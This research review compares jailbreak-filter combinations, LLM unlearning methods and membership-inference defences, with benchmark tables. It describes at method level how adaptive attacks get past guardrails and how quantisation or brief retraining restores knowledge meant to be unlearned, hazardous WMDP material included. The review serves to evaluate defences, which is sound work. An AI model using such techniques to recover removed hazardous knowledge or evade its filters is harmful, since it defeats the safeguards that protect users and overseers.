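If defences have different weaknesses, developers can combine them instead of choosing one. When any one filter can block a request, the combination stops everything that each filter stops alone. On Vicuna, WildGuard let through 60% of ReNeLLM's requests and Prompt Guard 2 let through 94%, but the two together let through 43%.

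Luo and Han recommend three combinations for different purposes. They selected these combinations on Vicuna and GPT-3.5, then tested them on two newer models with a mostly different set of 200 harmful requests. The table shows the average percentage by which each combination reduced attack success, so higher is better. The last column shows how many harmless XSTest requests each combination blocked on GPT-5.4-mini.

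| Combination | Vicuna and GPT-3.5 | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two input filters, a safety reminder and three output filters | 97.4% | 100.0% | 96.3% | 7.6% |
| Two input filters and two output filters | 94.6% | 92.3% | 96.1% | 8.0% |
| Two small input filters | 86.7% | 90.4% | 84.8% | 1.2% |

The order is the same in all three tests, but some of the gaps depend on very few requests. The average weights every attack equally, even those that rarely work. DSN succeeded on only four of 200 requests (2%) to the undefended GPT-5.4-mini. One more success or failure among those four would move a combination's average by five points, more than the gap between second and third place.

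Luo and Han's tables also contain errors of about three points. On Vicuna, two input filters blocked the Adaptive attack every time, but it succeeded 3% of the time when two output filters were added. Adding a filter that can only block requests should never increase attack success.

A larger uncertainty is how the combinations would perform against adaptive attacks. Luo and Han chose their attacks for their success on undefended models, and acknowledge that this may miss attacks aimed at particular defences. They argue that choosing a different attack for each defence would bias the comparison, since the choice could favour one defence over another. But a tester can use the same search method and query budget against every defence and still let the search adapt, as Nasr and colleagues did with their seven defences. They also report that their adaptive attacks got past several guardrails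 combined. The reductions of 85% to 100% in the table therefore apply to static attacks, and the order of the three combinations under adaptive attack is unknown.

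## Does the best unlearning method survive other metrics and later changes to the model?

The best unlearning method depends heavily on what the tester measures. In one comparison of eight methods, leaving privacy out of the score moves the winner to sixth place and the last-placed method to first. Changing the model after unlearning has a more mixed effect on the ranking. Storing the model's weights at lower precision brings back forgotten material for most methods but largely preserves their order. Retraining on a few forgotten examples also brings back forgotten material, and in one study reverses the order of about a third of the pairs of methods.

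### How the main methods work

Gradient ascent runs ordinary training in reverse, adjusting the model's weights to make the correct answers in the forget set less probable. The push never weakens, however improbable an answer becomes, so the model soon loses the ability to write sensible text. GradDiff (gradient difference) limits this damage by also training normally on the retain set.

NPO pushes less hard as it succeeds. Let p be the probability that the current model gives to a forget answer, and p₀ the probability that the original model gave to it. NPO minimises

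−(2/β) log σ(−β log(p/p₀)),

where σ is the logistic function and β is a setting. The strength of the push on log p is 2σ(β log(p/p₀)), which is 1 at the start. With β = 0.5, it falls to 0.18 once the answer is a hundredth as probable as it was. SimNPO replaces the comparison with the original model by a fixed margin, and divides log p by the length of the answer.

RMU targets the model's internal activations instead of its answers. It moves the activations for forget text towards a random vector and keeps those for retain text close to their original values.

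### Ranking with and without privacy

*OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) compared eight unlearning methods on the TOFU benchmark using ten metrics. Four are GradDiff, NPO, SimNPO and RMU. The other four are UNDIAL, AltPO, IdkNLL and IdkDPO. UNDIAL trains the model to copy its own predictions, but with less confidence in the forget answers. AltPO trains it to prefer plausible alternative answers that it generated. IdkNLL and IdkDPO train it in different ways to say "I don't know".

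The researchers combined the metrics into three scores from 0 to 1, where higher is better. The memorisation score measures how little of the forgotten material remains. The privacy score measures how closely membership inference results match those for the retrained reference. The utility score covers the model's answers to other questions and the fluency of its text.

| Method | Memorisation | Privacy | Utility | All three combined | Combined without privacy |
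|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| IdkNLL | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| IdkDPO | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.87 |

GradDiff has the best memorisation score, while SimNPO has the best privacy and utility scores and leads overall. The combined score is a harmonic mean, 3/(1/a + 1/b + 1/c), which is low whenever any one of the three scores is low. With a simple average, SimNPO would still be first, at 0.65, but GradDiff would rise from last to second, at 0.59.

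Leaving out privacy reverses the order of 19 of the 28 pairs of methods. Another three pairs were tied when privacy was included. Some of the reversals depend on gaps of 0.01 or 0.02, but GradDiff's move from last to first does not.

The second ranking favours forgetting too much if the goal is to match the retrained reference model. That model scores only 0.31 for memorisation, because it guesses some answers correctly. Its memorisation and utility scores combine to 0.47, which is below the scores of six of the eight methods, although Dorna and colleagues repeat its three-part score of 0.58 in their second table. The second ranking makes more sense for hazardous knowledge, where less leakage is always better.

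The researchers' tuning may also have affected the order. They tried up to 27 settings for each method and chose the one with the best combination of memorisation and utility. They left out privacy because measuring it requires a retrained model, which a developer would rarely have. This favours aggressive settings, and a gentler version of GradDiff might have scored better on privacy. The researchers acknowledge that the choice of settings can change the ranking significantly, and they do not claim that their way of ranking methods is ideal. Their results also come from one model with 1 billion parameters and have no error intervals, so SimNPO's lead of 0.01 over RMU means little.

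*BLADE* (2026) reports a very different order on a larger model that had to forget 1% of TOFU's authors instead of 10%. SimNPO comes last of eight methods, with a combined score of 0.22, compared with 0.64 for NPO, 0.49 for GradDiff and 0.43 for RMU. Among these four, five of the six pairs are reversed relative to the ranking that includes privacy, but only one is reversed relative to the ranking that excludes it. The score in *BLADE* covers leakage and the quality of other answers but not privacy, which probably explains most of the disagreement.

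### Testing the metrics themselves

Unlearning methods can be ranked reliably only if the metrics are reliable. To test 12 metrics, Dorna and colleagues trained 30 models that had the knowledge in the forget set and 30 that did not. The first group was trained on the facts in various forms, such as reworded answers or biographies. The second was trained on similar text with wrong answers or about other people. The researchers also varied the learning rate and the length of training, so that a metric could not do well in the test just by detecting one style of training.

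They measured a metric's faithfulness by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the metric gives a higher score to a randomly chosen model with the knowledge than to a randomly chosen model without it. ROUGE, a common measure of word overlap between the model's answer and the true one, has an AUC of 0.79, so it puts about 21% of the 900 possible pairs in the wrong order, counting ties as half.

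The second test, for robustness, started with about 400 unlearned models. For each metric, the researchers kept the models that had lost no more than 20% of their utility and appeared, by that metric, to have forgotten. They then quantised these models, compressing each weight to 4 bits, and checked whether the metric rose. The robustness score is the metric's value before quantisation divided by its value after, capped at 1 (the paper's notation appears to swap the two).

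In a separate test, they trained the models on the forget set again for one pass. They divided the metric's rise in a retrained reference by its rise in the unlearned model and again capped the result at 1. A score of 0.5 means the metric rose twice as much in the unlearned model, which suggests that the model had kept some knowledge that the metric did not detect.

| Metric | Faithfulness | Robustness to quantisation | Robustness to relearning | Overall |
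|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Exact memorisation | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Paraphrased probability | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| Membership inference (MinK++) | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.61 |

Extraction strength ranked first. It measures how little of the true answer a tester must give the model before it completes the rest exactly. Exact memorisation, the share of tokens in the true answer that the model predicts correctly, ranked second. The truth ratio, which compares the probabilities of a correct and an incorrect answer, was the most faithful metric but did poorly on relearning.

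The memorisation score in the ranking of methods uses the first four metrics in the table. One of them, the probability of a reworded correct answer, was the least faithful of all 12 but qualified because it scored so well on relearning. The four membership inference metrics used for the privacy score were among the least robust to quantisation, so the privacy score that ranks SimNPO first could change if a developer quantised the models.

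Rewording the question is an easier test because it doesn't require changing the model. Dorna and colleagues cite work by Doshi and Stickland in which simple paraphrases raised the scores of supposedly unlearned models tenfold. That is strong evidence of hidden knowledge, but it would change the ranking of methods only if some were more sensitive to wording than others, which the tenfold figure alone does not show. In Dorna and colleagues' own test, the paraphrased version of ROUGE was more faithful than the ordinary one, at 0.89 against 0.79.

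### Quantisation

Developers often quantise models, rounding each weight to the nearest of a few values, so that they run on cheaper hardware. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* that this can undo unlearning. If the largest weight is 200, the rounded values are 25 apart at 4 bits and about 1.6 apart at 8 bits. Unlearning usually changes the weights only slightly, to protect utility, so at 4 bits most weights round to the same values as in the original model.

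The researchers tested gradient ascent and NPO on news articles and the Harry Potter books. They ran each method alone and with two ways of protecting utility: ordinary training on retained text, and keeping the model's predictions on that text close to the original ones. At full precision, the models with either protection kept on average 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget, but at 4 bits they kept 83%. Results at 8 bits were close to those at full precision.

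The table shows scores for reproducing the forgotten text word for word and for answering questions about it, first at full precision and then at 4 bits. Lower scores mean less leakage.

| Method | News, text | News, questions | Books, text | Books, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent + retain training | 0.0 → 25.0 | 28.9 → 50.1 | 0.0 → 17.9 | 2.9 → 33.7 |
| Gradient ascent + prediction matching | 14.1 → 33.8 | 27.1 → 50.9 | 13.0 → 75.6 | 15.1 → 34.6 |
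| NPO + retain training | 0.3 → 33.2 | 46.1 → 51.4 | 0.4 → 66.0 | 13.4 → 31.9 |
| NPO + prediction matching | 16.6 → 34.1 | 36.6 → 53.7 | 12.4 → 70.9 | 13.7 → 34.2 |
| Original model | 58.4 → 34.2 | 63.9 → 54.4 | 99.8 → 85.3 | 59.4 → 36.8 |

Going from full precision to 4 bits mostly shrinks the gaps between methods rather than reversing their order. Only three of the 24 pairwise comparisons reverse, all on the question scores, and each reversed pair is less than 2.5 points apart at 4 bits. On the news questions, the four methods' scores span 19 points at full precision but less than 4 at 4 bits, where all four are close to the original model.

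Reproduction of the books shows the opposite effect. The two methods with retain training are nearly tied at full precision but 48 points apart after compression to 4 bits. A tester who looked only at full precision would have no reason to prefer gradient ascent, which reproduces far less of the text at 4 bits.

The ranking clearly reverses at 4 bits when the comparison includes a method designed for quantisation. Zhang and colleagues propose SURE, which uses a larger learning rate but changes only the parts of the model most involved in the forget set. In their tests on the books, NPO with retain training scored 3.2 for reproducing text at full precision, against 16.6 for gradient ascent with SURE and prediction matching. At 4 bits, the scores were 66.0 and 16.4. The paper gives two different full-precision scores for this version of NPO, 0.4 and 3.2, but the order reverses with either.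 However, SURE scored lower on retained material at 4 bits, with 35.5 against 53.2 for NPO. *KUDA* (2026) describes a newer method and also reports forgetting that survives 4-bit quantisation, with some loss of utility.

Quantisation does not always restore this much. Dorna and colleagues found that ROUGE and extraction strength on TOFU rose little after they quantised models to 4 bits, even though they chose models unlearned with a low learning rate, which should be the most vulnerable.

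### Relearning

Anyone with a model's weights can also train it further. In *Crossing the Margin Cliff*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 14 unlearning methods against the same relearning attacks on TOFU. The attacker trains the unlearned model on K of the 400 forget questions, and the researchers then test it on forget questions the attacker did not use. The main attack trains only a small set of added weights, called an adapter.

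The table shows six of the 14 methods on a model with 1 billion parameters, with their ranks among all 14 in brackets. The first column of scores averages four measures of leakage before the attack, and the next two show ROUGE after it. Lower scores are better except for utility, which the researchers measured before the attack.

| Method | Leakage before | After K = 1 | After K = 20 | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
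| PDU | 0.024 (1) | 0.144 (1) | 0.428 (8) | 0.000 |
| RMU | 0.279 (3) | 0.320 (9) | 0.471 (13) | 0.571 |
| NPO | 0.296 (4) | 0.245 (4=) | 0.348 (3) | 0.300 |
| GradDiff | 0.357 (8) | 0.309 (8) | 0.429 (9) | 0.470 |
| UNDIAL | 0.505 (9) | 0.280 (7) | 0.381 (6) | 0.574 |
| SimNPO | 0.533 (11) | 0.374 (12) | 0.458 (12) | 0.594 |

Of the 91 pairs of methods, 29 (32%) reverse order between the first column and K = 20, and more than half of these reversals involve RMU or PDU. Part of the change could come from the metrics, because the first column does not use ROUGE alone. Between K = 1 and K = 20, which use the same metric, 18 pairs reverse, seven of them involving PDU. The ranking also depends on the attacker's technique. When the attacker retrained all the weights on 20 examples, RMU came seventh instead of thirteenth.

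The methods that score best after relearning are fairly consistent across model sizes. NPO and four of its variants take the first five places on models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and the differences among them are too small to matter. But when the 1-billion-parameter model had to forget only 5% of the authors, plain NPO scored 0.267 and the same four variants scored between 0.456 and 0.473, behind GradDiff and UNDIAL. Before relearning, NPO and these variants had been practically tied.

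Yin and colleagues explain the general weakness by taking the most uncertain point in each answer and subtracting the log-probability of the most likely wrong token from that of the correct one. On the smallest model, this margin averages −4.01 for the retrained reference and between −2.33 and −0.14 for the 14 methods. The correct token is therefore still closer to being the most likely one than in a model that never saw the answer, and a little training is enough to restore the answer. The same pattern held in 41 of 42 combinations of method and model size. The exception was GradDiff on the largest model, which it had badly damaged.

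Their remedy, Margin Calibration, is a short extra round of training that keeps pushing the margin down. It reduced ROUGE after the 20-example attack from 0.41 to 0.18 on average and helped every method, but utility fell from 0.27 to 0.11. It also changed the ranking, since NPO beats SimNPO by 11 points without the extra training but loses by 22 points with it. SimNPO's new lead depends on the attacker. With a larger adapter, NPO did slightly better, scoring 0.248 against SimNPO's 0.272 (lower is better). When the attacker retrained all the weights on 50 examples, SimNPO was far ahead, at 0.044 against 0.268.

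Some studies report only how much a model regains, which can rank methods misleadingly because a model that forgot little has little to regain. For example, *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) sets every method's score to zero at the start of relearning, then finds that models unlearned with gradient ascent or NPO recover quickly. To avoid this problem, *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) saves each model after every pass of training, attacks every saved version, and compares versions that had forgotten equally well. Its own method still helped in this comparison on both datasets.

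An attacker may not need the forgotten data to recover what a model was meant to unlearn. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) cites a study by Deeb and Roger in which similar facts were enough to recover supposedly removed knowledge, and one by Bakman and colleagues in which a single step of fine-tuning was enough. These results show that unlearning is fragile, but they don't show which method is least fragile.

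### Forgetting too much

The model that NPO broke in the WMDP tests got a perfect score for leakage. Its answers were gibberish, and the language model that Reisizadeh and colleagues used as a judge detected no leakage in them at any number of tries. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, gradient ascent without protection for utility similarly scored zero for leakage at every precision, but it also scored zero on the material the model should have kept.

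Rounding a model to 4 bits can partly undo this kind of damage, along with the forgetting. On the news articles, plain NPO also scored zero for both leakage and retained knowledge at full precision. At 4 bits, its retained knowledge rose to 27.9, and its score for reproducing forgotten text rose to 16.2. PDU probably fell from first place under relearning for a similar reason, since its utility was zero before the attack.

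Ataee and Triantafillou tested 12 unlearning methods on an 8-billion-parameter model using WMDP, the benchmark of hazardous knowledge. They compared the accuracy lost on hazardous questions (forgetting) with the accuracy lost in related subjects that the model should still know, such as virology and computer security (collateral damage). They then gave 11 of the methods the same relearning budget. The table shows seven of those 11. Losses are percentages of the original accuracy, and the last column is in percentage points.

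| Method | Lost on hazardous questions | Lost on related subjects | Difference | Regained by relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoKU+FILA | 58.9% | 59.0% | −0.1 | 0 to 1.2 |
| Gradient ascent | 55.1% | 57.4% | −2.3 | 0 to 1.2 |
| GradDiff | 55.1% | 59.0% | −3.9 | 0 to 1.2 |
| Adaptive RMU | 53.9% | 49.2% | +4.7 | 30.2 |
| RMU | 48.4% | 27.9% | +20.5 | 27.4 |
| NPO | 29.4% | 16.4% | +13.0 | 5.9 to 30.2 |
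| Obliviate | 0.6% | 0.0% | +0.6 | −0.2 to 0.6 |

The first three methods appear to forget most and to resist relearning almost completely because they ruined the model. Even ordinary text became at least a hundred times harder for it to predict. With Obliviate, the model also regained almost nothing, because almost nothing had been removed. RMU was the most selective method and one of the worst at resisting relearning. Ranking these methods only by how much the model regained would put Obliviate and the first three methods ahead of RMU.

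Ataee and Triantafillou also warn that these patterns depend on the model. RMU barely changed a larger, 32-billion-parameter model, so its rank in the table may not hold for other models.

Requiring a minimum level of utility would remove the broken models from a ranking. Dorna and colleagues set a minimum when they tested their metrics but not when they ranked the methods. If they had also required a utility score of at least 0.8 in the ranking, RMU, UNDIAL and GradDiff would have dropped out. The winner among the other five would still depend on whether the score included privacy. SimNPO would rank first with privacy included, but without it AltPO would rank first and SimNPO fourth.

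## Which privacy defence looks best when the most exposed records are tested?

HAMP ranks first of five heuristic defences (ones without a mathematical guarantee) on records like the most exposed ones, but an attacker can still identify 28.5% of those records. DFKD, which looks most private on ordinary records, ranks fourth. DP-SGD leaks far less than all five at accuracies up to about 91%, even with settings that make its mathematical guarantee meaningless. Aerni and colleagues obtained these results by testing image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes.

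### The likelihood-ratio attack

Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, introduced the attack behind most of these results. In this version of membership inference, the attacker can see how confident a model is in a record's label. High confidence alone is weak evidence that the record was in the training data, because a model can be confident about an easy image it has never seen. The attacker therefore works out what confidence is normal for that particular record:

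1. Train many "shadow models" on similar data, some with the record and some without it.
2. Convert each shadow model's confidence p in the record's label into a score, log(p/(1 − p)).
3. Fit one normal distribution to the scores of the models trained with the record, and another to the scores of those trained without it.
4. Calculate the target model's score, and divide its probability density under the "with" distribution by its density under the "without" distribution. If the ratio is above a threshold, guess that the record was in the training data.

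Suppose the target model is 99.3% confident, which gives a score of 5. For an unusual image, the shadow models might average 6 with the image and 2 without it, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The ratio is then about 55, which is strong evidence that the image was in the training data. For an easy image, the averages might be 6 and 5. The ratio is then 0.6, so the same confidence is slight evidence against membership.

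Carlini and colleagues measure success by the true positive rate, the share of training records that the attacker correctly flags. They fix the false positive rate, the share of other records flagged by mistake, at a very low value such as 0.1%. At that rate, random guessing would find 0.1% of the training records. If half of the records examined were in the training data, a true positive rate of 10% means about 100 correct flags for every wrong one.

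Accuracy does not show whether an attacker can be sure about anyone. An older attack, which flags the records a model handles best as training data, was right 60% of the time on a CIFAR-10 model. But among the 1% of records it ranked most likely to be training data, it was right only 48% of the time, and at a false positive rate of 0.1% it found no training records. Carlini and colleagues also imagine an attack that identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random about the rest. Its accuracy is 50.05%, the same as a useless attack with a 50.05% chance of being right about each person.

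### Population and individual privacy

Aerni and colleagues argue that measuring attacks at a low false positive rate is not enough if the tester still pools all the records. Their example is an invented defence called "name and shame", which outputs 1 if one particular person is in the training data and 0 otherwise. It exposes that person completely and protects everyone else. In a pooled test of |D| records, the true positive rate can exceed the false positive rate by at most 1/|D|. With 50,000 records, that is 0.002 percentage points, so the defence passes. Adding more records makes it look even better, although the named person is just as exposed.

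Real data show a milder version of the same problem. Aerni and colleagues used 20,000 undefended models, each trained on a random half of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. With results pooled over all the images, the attack identified about 4% of the training records at a false positive rate of 0.1%. When the researchers calculated a separate rate for each image, the attack detected the most exposed one in 99.9% of the models trained on it. The most exposed images were mislabelled, ambiguous or atypical, such as people labelled "truck" or a boat on land.

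Medical data may have the same problem. *TRAP* (Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit by Knolle and colleagues of medical imaging models. In that audit, the attack barely beat chance overall but identified some patients almost perfectly, and these patients came disproportionately from under-represented groups.

### Planted records

Measuring the risk to a single record at a false positive rate of 0.1% takes thousands of training runs, too many to repeat for every defence. Aerni and colleagues instead use 500 test records, known as canaries. For each defence, they train 64 models, add each canary to the training data of a random half of them, and attack each model using the other 63 as shadow models. This gives 32,000 guesses. Half are about canaries that the model never saw, so the 0.1% limit allows 16 false positives.

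The planted records should be about as exposed as the worst real one. The attack identified only 63% of the 500 most exposed real images, compared with 99.9% for the worst image, because the risk falls quickly after the first few. Images with random wrong labels came much closer to 99.9%, because a model cannot work out a random label from other images and has to memorise it. Planted records should also have little in common. If many of them show boats on land, for example, the model will learn to recognise boats on land rather than memorise each image.

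The researchers checked this match only on undefended models. For each defence, they chose records and an attack by considering how the defence works.

| Defence | How it works | Planted records | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAMP | Trains the model to be less confident, then hides its real confidence scores | Mislabelled images | Uses only predicted labels |
| RelaxLoss | Keeps the training error from falling below a set level | Mislabelled images | Likelihood ratio |
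| SELENA | Trains 25 models on overlapping parts of the data, then trains a final model on predictions from those that did not see each record | Mislabelled images with a duplicate | Likelihood ratio |
| DFKD | Trains the final model on synthetic images labelled by a model that saw the real data | Mislabelled images | Likelihood ratio |
| Self-supervised learning | Learns image features without labels, then adds a simple classifier | Images from another dataset | Likelihood ratio on the similarity of features |

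HAMP replaces the model's confidence scores with random ones but keeps the order of the predicted classes. This defeats an attack that depends on confidence, but the predicted label still gives some information about whether an image was in the training set. Aerni and colleagues gave the model 18 flipped or shifted versions of each image and recorded which ones it classified correctly. A simple classifier trained on the shadow models' results then used this record to predict whether the image was in the training set. On ordinary records, this attack found almost three times as many training images as the standard attack.

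The researchers needed different records and a different attack to test self-supervised learning. Its feature extractor is trained without labels, so mislabelling an image does not make it more exposed. Instead, they planted images from ImageNet, a different collection of photographs, each from a different class. Training makes the extractor produce similar features for altered versions of the same image, so the attack checks whether those features are unusually similar.

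SELENA's designers proved that its group of models reveals nothing about a record to someone who queries only that record. But the final model also learns from the group's predictions for similar records. If a mislabelled image has a near-duplicate, models trained on the mislabelled image can pass its wrong label to the final model when they classify the duplicate. The attack found 13.8% of mislabelled images when they had no planted duplicates and 52.7% when they did.

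### The order before and after

The table shows true positive rates at a false positive rate of 0.1%, where a lower true positive rate is better. The accuracy figures are for the models with planted records.

| Defence | Ordinary records, standard attack | Rank | Planted records, adapted attack | Rank | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFKD | 1.3% | 1 | 72.2% | 4 | 91.8% |
| HAMP | 2.1% | 2 | 28.5% | 1 | 88.0% |
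| RelaxLoss | 2.2% | 3 | 74.1% | 5 | 88.6% |
| Self-supervised (SimCLR) | 5.8% | 4 | 40.6% | 2 | 88.1% |
| SELENA | 6.8% | 5 | 52.7% | 3 | 92.9% |
| No defence | 13.4% | – | 100.0% | – | 94.1% |

Five of the ten pairs of defences reverse, so the two rankings are uncorrelated (Kendall's tau is 0). Aerni and colleagues also tested MoCo, a second form of self-supervised learning, whose rate rose from 2.0% to 65.0%. Six pairs reverse if MoCo replaces SimCLR.

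The gaps among the first three defences on ordinary records are below one point, but DFKD and SELENA clearly swap places. DFKD leads SELENA by 5.5 points on ordinary records and trails it by 19.5 on planted ones, although the attack is the same in both tests and the two defences have similar accuracy. When both are tested on mislabelled images without planted duplicates, DFKD trails by even more, 72.2% to 13.8%.

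The choice of records affects the ranking more than the choice of attack does. On ordinary records, the adapted attacks raise HAMP's rate to about 6% and SimCLR's to about 18%, but DFKD still ranks first. Switching to planted records while keeping the adapted attacks reverses the order of seven of the ten pairs of defences.

HAMP's first place is much less certain than DFKD's fall in the ranking. If every defence were tested on the same mislabelled images, SELENA would come first at 13.8%, SimCLR second at about 18% and HAMP third. Aerni and colleagues have good reason to use different records for different defences, since a defence should protect even the records it exposes most. But each result then shows only that a defence leaks at least that much, so a better attack could change the order.

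A better attack on HAMP seems likely to exist. When the researchers removed the part of HAMP that hides confidence scores, the standard attack found more than twice as many planted records as the label-only attack had found with that part in place. They suspect that more computationally intensive label-only attacks could close this gap, which would put HAMP behind SimCLR and SELENA. SimCLR also faced a stronger attacker, who could see the output of its feature extractor, while HAMP's attacker saw only predicted labels.

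SELENA's score depends on how often the duplicates are in the training data. Each duplicate was included only half the time, which limits the attack's success rate to about 50%. When the researchers put a copy of every mislabelled image in every model's training data, the rate rose to 99.7%. They consider this setting less realistic because they found no near-duplicates in CIFAR-10 that were both mislabelled.

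### DP-SGD at equal accuracy

DP-SGD can come with a guarantee called differential privacy. For any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set of possible outcomes E, the guarantee is

P(outcome in E | D) ≤ e^ε · P(outcome in E | D′) + δ,

where δ is a very small allowance. A smaller ε gives a stronger guarantee. For membership inference, it means that the true positive rate is at most e^ε times the false positive rate, plus δ. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, an ε of 1 limits the true positive rate to about 0.27%. With an ε of 8, the calculated limit is above 100%, so it gives no protection.

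Strong privacy guarantees require a lot of noise, which reduces accuracy. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier results on CIFAR-10 in which the best accuracy was 60% at an ε of about 1, and exceeding 80% required weakening the guarantee to an ε of about 8.

Earlier papers favoured heuristic defences because they compared them with less accurate DP-SGD models. None of the original evaluations of the five defences included a DP-SGD model with more than 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Most used a basic version of DP-SGD and required a moderate guarantee, with ε no higher than about 8. The heuristic defences had no guarantee but were much more accurate, so they seemed to offer a better trade-off between privacy and accuracy.

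Aerni and colleagues treated DP-SGD as another heuristic defence, without requiring a meaningful privacy guarantee. They greatly reduced the noise and used newer training techniques, such as averaging gradients over eight altered copies of each image before clipping. They then attacked the models using three kinds of planted records and reported the worst result.

| DP-SGD setting | ε | Ordinary records | Planted records | Accuracy |
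|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium accuracy | about 3,558 | 0.7% | 2.7% | 88.3% |
| High accuracy | about 180 million | 2.2% | 9.5% | 91.1% |
| Very high accuracy | about 1.1 billion | 4.8% | 63.2% | 91.8% |

At about 88% accuracy, DP-SGD leaks a tenth as much as HAMP, the best heuristic defence in the study. When DP-SGD reaches 91.1% accuracy, SELENA and DFKD, the defences closest to it in accuracy, leak 5.5 and 7.6 times as much.

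However, SELENA and DFKD are slightly more accurate than that version of DP-SGD, and raising DP-SGD's accuracy by another 0.7 points increased its leakage from 9.5% to 63.2%. At that level it leaks only 9 points less than DFKD, which has almost the same accuracy, while SELENA is more accurate and leaks less. DP-SGD is therefore clearly the best defence up to about 91% accuracy, but not near 92%. Aerni and colleagues suspect that no defence can do well at that level without public data, because a model may have to memorise rare examples to classify similar ones correctly.

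DP-SGD's low scores are also only lower bounds on its leakage. The researchers knew of no adapted attack that beats the likelihood-ratio attack when the attacker sees only the final model. No theory yet explains why DP-SGD protects records so well with so little noise. Its guarantee covers the worst possible data, so ordinary data may leak less than the guarantee allows.

### Later tests on classifiers

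The five-defence study covers one dataset, and leakage varies greatly between datasets. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel and Sánchez, 2026) tested the likelihood-ratio attack on undefended models. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the attack identified 15.8% of training records in CIFAR-100, a dataset of photographs in 100 classes, but only 0.3% in a dataset of traffic signs.

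They argue that earlier tests exaggerate the danger because the models fit their training data too closely. On CIFAR-10, ordinary remedies such as altering the training images in more varied ways cut the attack's success from 10.3% to 2.7%, while accuracy rose from 93.6% to 94.1%. Starting from a model pretrained on ImageNet cut the attack's success to 0.5%, with 97.0% accuracy.

Jebreel and Sánchez also question how far an attacker could trust a positive result. In practice, few of the records an attacker checks will be in the training data, and the attacker must set the threshold using shadow models alone. When 1% of the records were members, on average only about two thirds of those flagged in attacks on the better-trained CIFAR-10 models were actually members, even though the attacker aimed for a false positive rate of 0.001%. The lists of flagged records also overlapped little between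 training runs.

These results are pooled, so they do not show that the most exposed records are safe. Unstable lists also matter less for the individual rates that Aerni and colleagues report, because the attack finds an image with a rate of 99.9% in almost every run. But the results suggest that a test with planted records should include a well-trained ordinary model among its baselines.

Other researchers have adopted that test. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) also uses 500 mislabelled records and 64 models. Modi and colleagues reproduced the 28.5% result for HAMP, then ran the same label-only attack on their own defence, which repeatedly removes the records with the largest gradients during training. Without added noise, this defence cut the attack's success to 0.95%.

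That is lower than any DP-SGD result on planted records in the earlier study, but the test suits this defence unusually well. Mislabelled images tend to have large gradients, so the filter removes the records the tester planted. The label-only attack also ignores confidence scores, which the filter does not hide. Modi and colleagues acknowledge that their results may reveal a blind spot in current tests. They checked whether removing some records exposed others, and found none as exposed as a planted record under ordinary DP-SGD.

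They also tried to design a planted image that would escape the filter, but the filter always caught it. A stronger attacker, who could control gradients directly, made the filter harmful. This attacker planted two groups of records whose effects on the model cancelled out, so when the filter removed one group, it exposed the other. On handwritten digits, the attack gave a lower bound on ε for the planted groups of 4.43 without the filter and 27.26 with it. Attempts to reproduce the effect with ordinary inputs failed.

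### Evidence from language models

*Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) reports that the likelihood-ratio attack can also succeed against pretrained language models. There is much less evidence about how defences rank. *Decomposing Memorization Reduction in Privacy-Preserving Fine-Tuning of SLMs for CSIRTs* (2026) reports that none of the earlier studies it surveys tested two defences on the same planted records.

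Two recent comparisons disagree about differential privacy, and both use average scores. *Pop Quiz Attack* (2026) tested three kinds of defence on six language models and found that the one based on differential privacy protected best. But that defence uses private data to generate synthetic examples, so the result is only weak evidence about DP-SGD.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found the opposite with TRAP, a heuristic defence for fine-tuning. They split the training data in half and train a reference model on one half. While the target model trains on the other half, each token adds this penalty to the usual training loss:

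w · max(0, log p − log p_ref − c),

where p and p_ref are the probabilities that the target and reference models give the correct token, and w and c are settings. Both models can learn general patterns, so the penalty mainly affects details that appear only in the target's half. On student essays and clinical cases, TRAP reduced memorisation almost to the level of an untrained model at little cost in utility, while differential privacy lost most of the benefit of fine-tuning.

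This does not overturn the result for image classifiers. A model that has lost most of the benefit of fine-tuning is the kind of weak baseline that Aerni and colleagues criticise, unless a version with less noise would do no better. The leakage score is also an average. It is 2|AUC − ½|, where AUC is the chance that a sensitive passage from the training data scores higher than one from outside it. A defence that fully exposed 1% of passages and revealed nothing about the rest would score only 0.01, close to the ideal of 0. The worst case that Ustaomeroglu and colleagues report is the highest of several such averages, not the score for the most exposed passage.

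*Memorization Is Not Extraction* (2026) does test planted records. It fine-tuned a small language model with differential privacy, at ε from 0.05 to 16, and found no measurable memorisation, even of records planted up to eight times. This is good evidence that private training can protect unusual records in language models, but it does not show whether a heuristic defence would protect them as well at the same utility.

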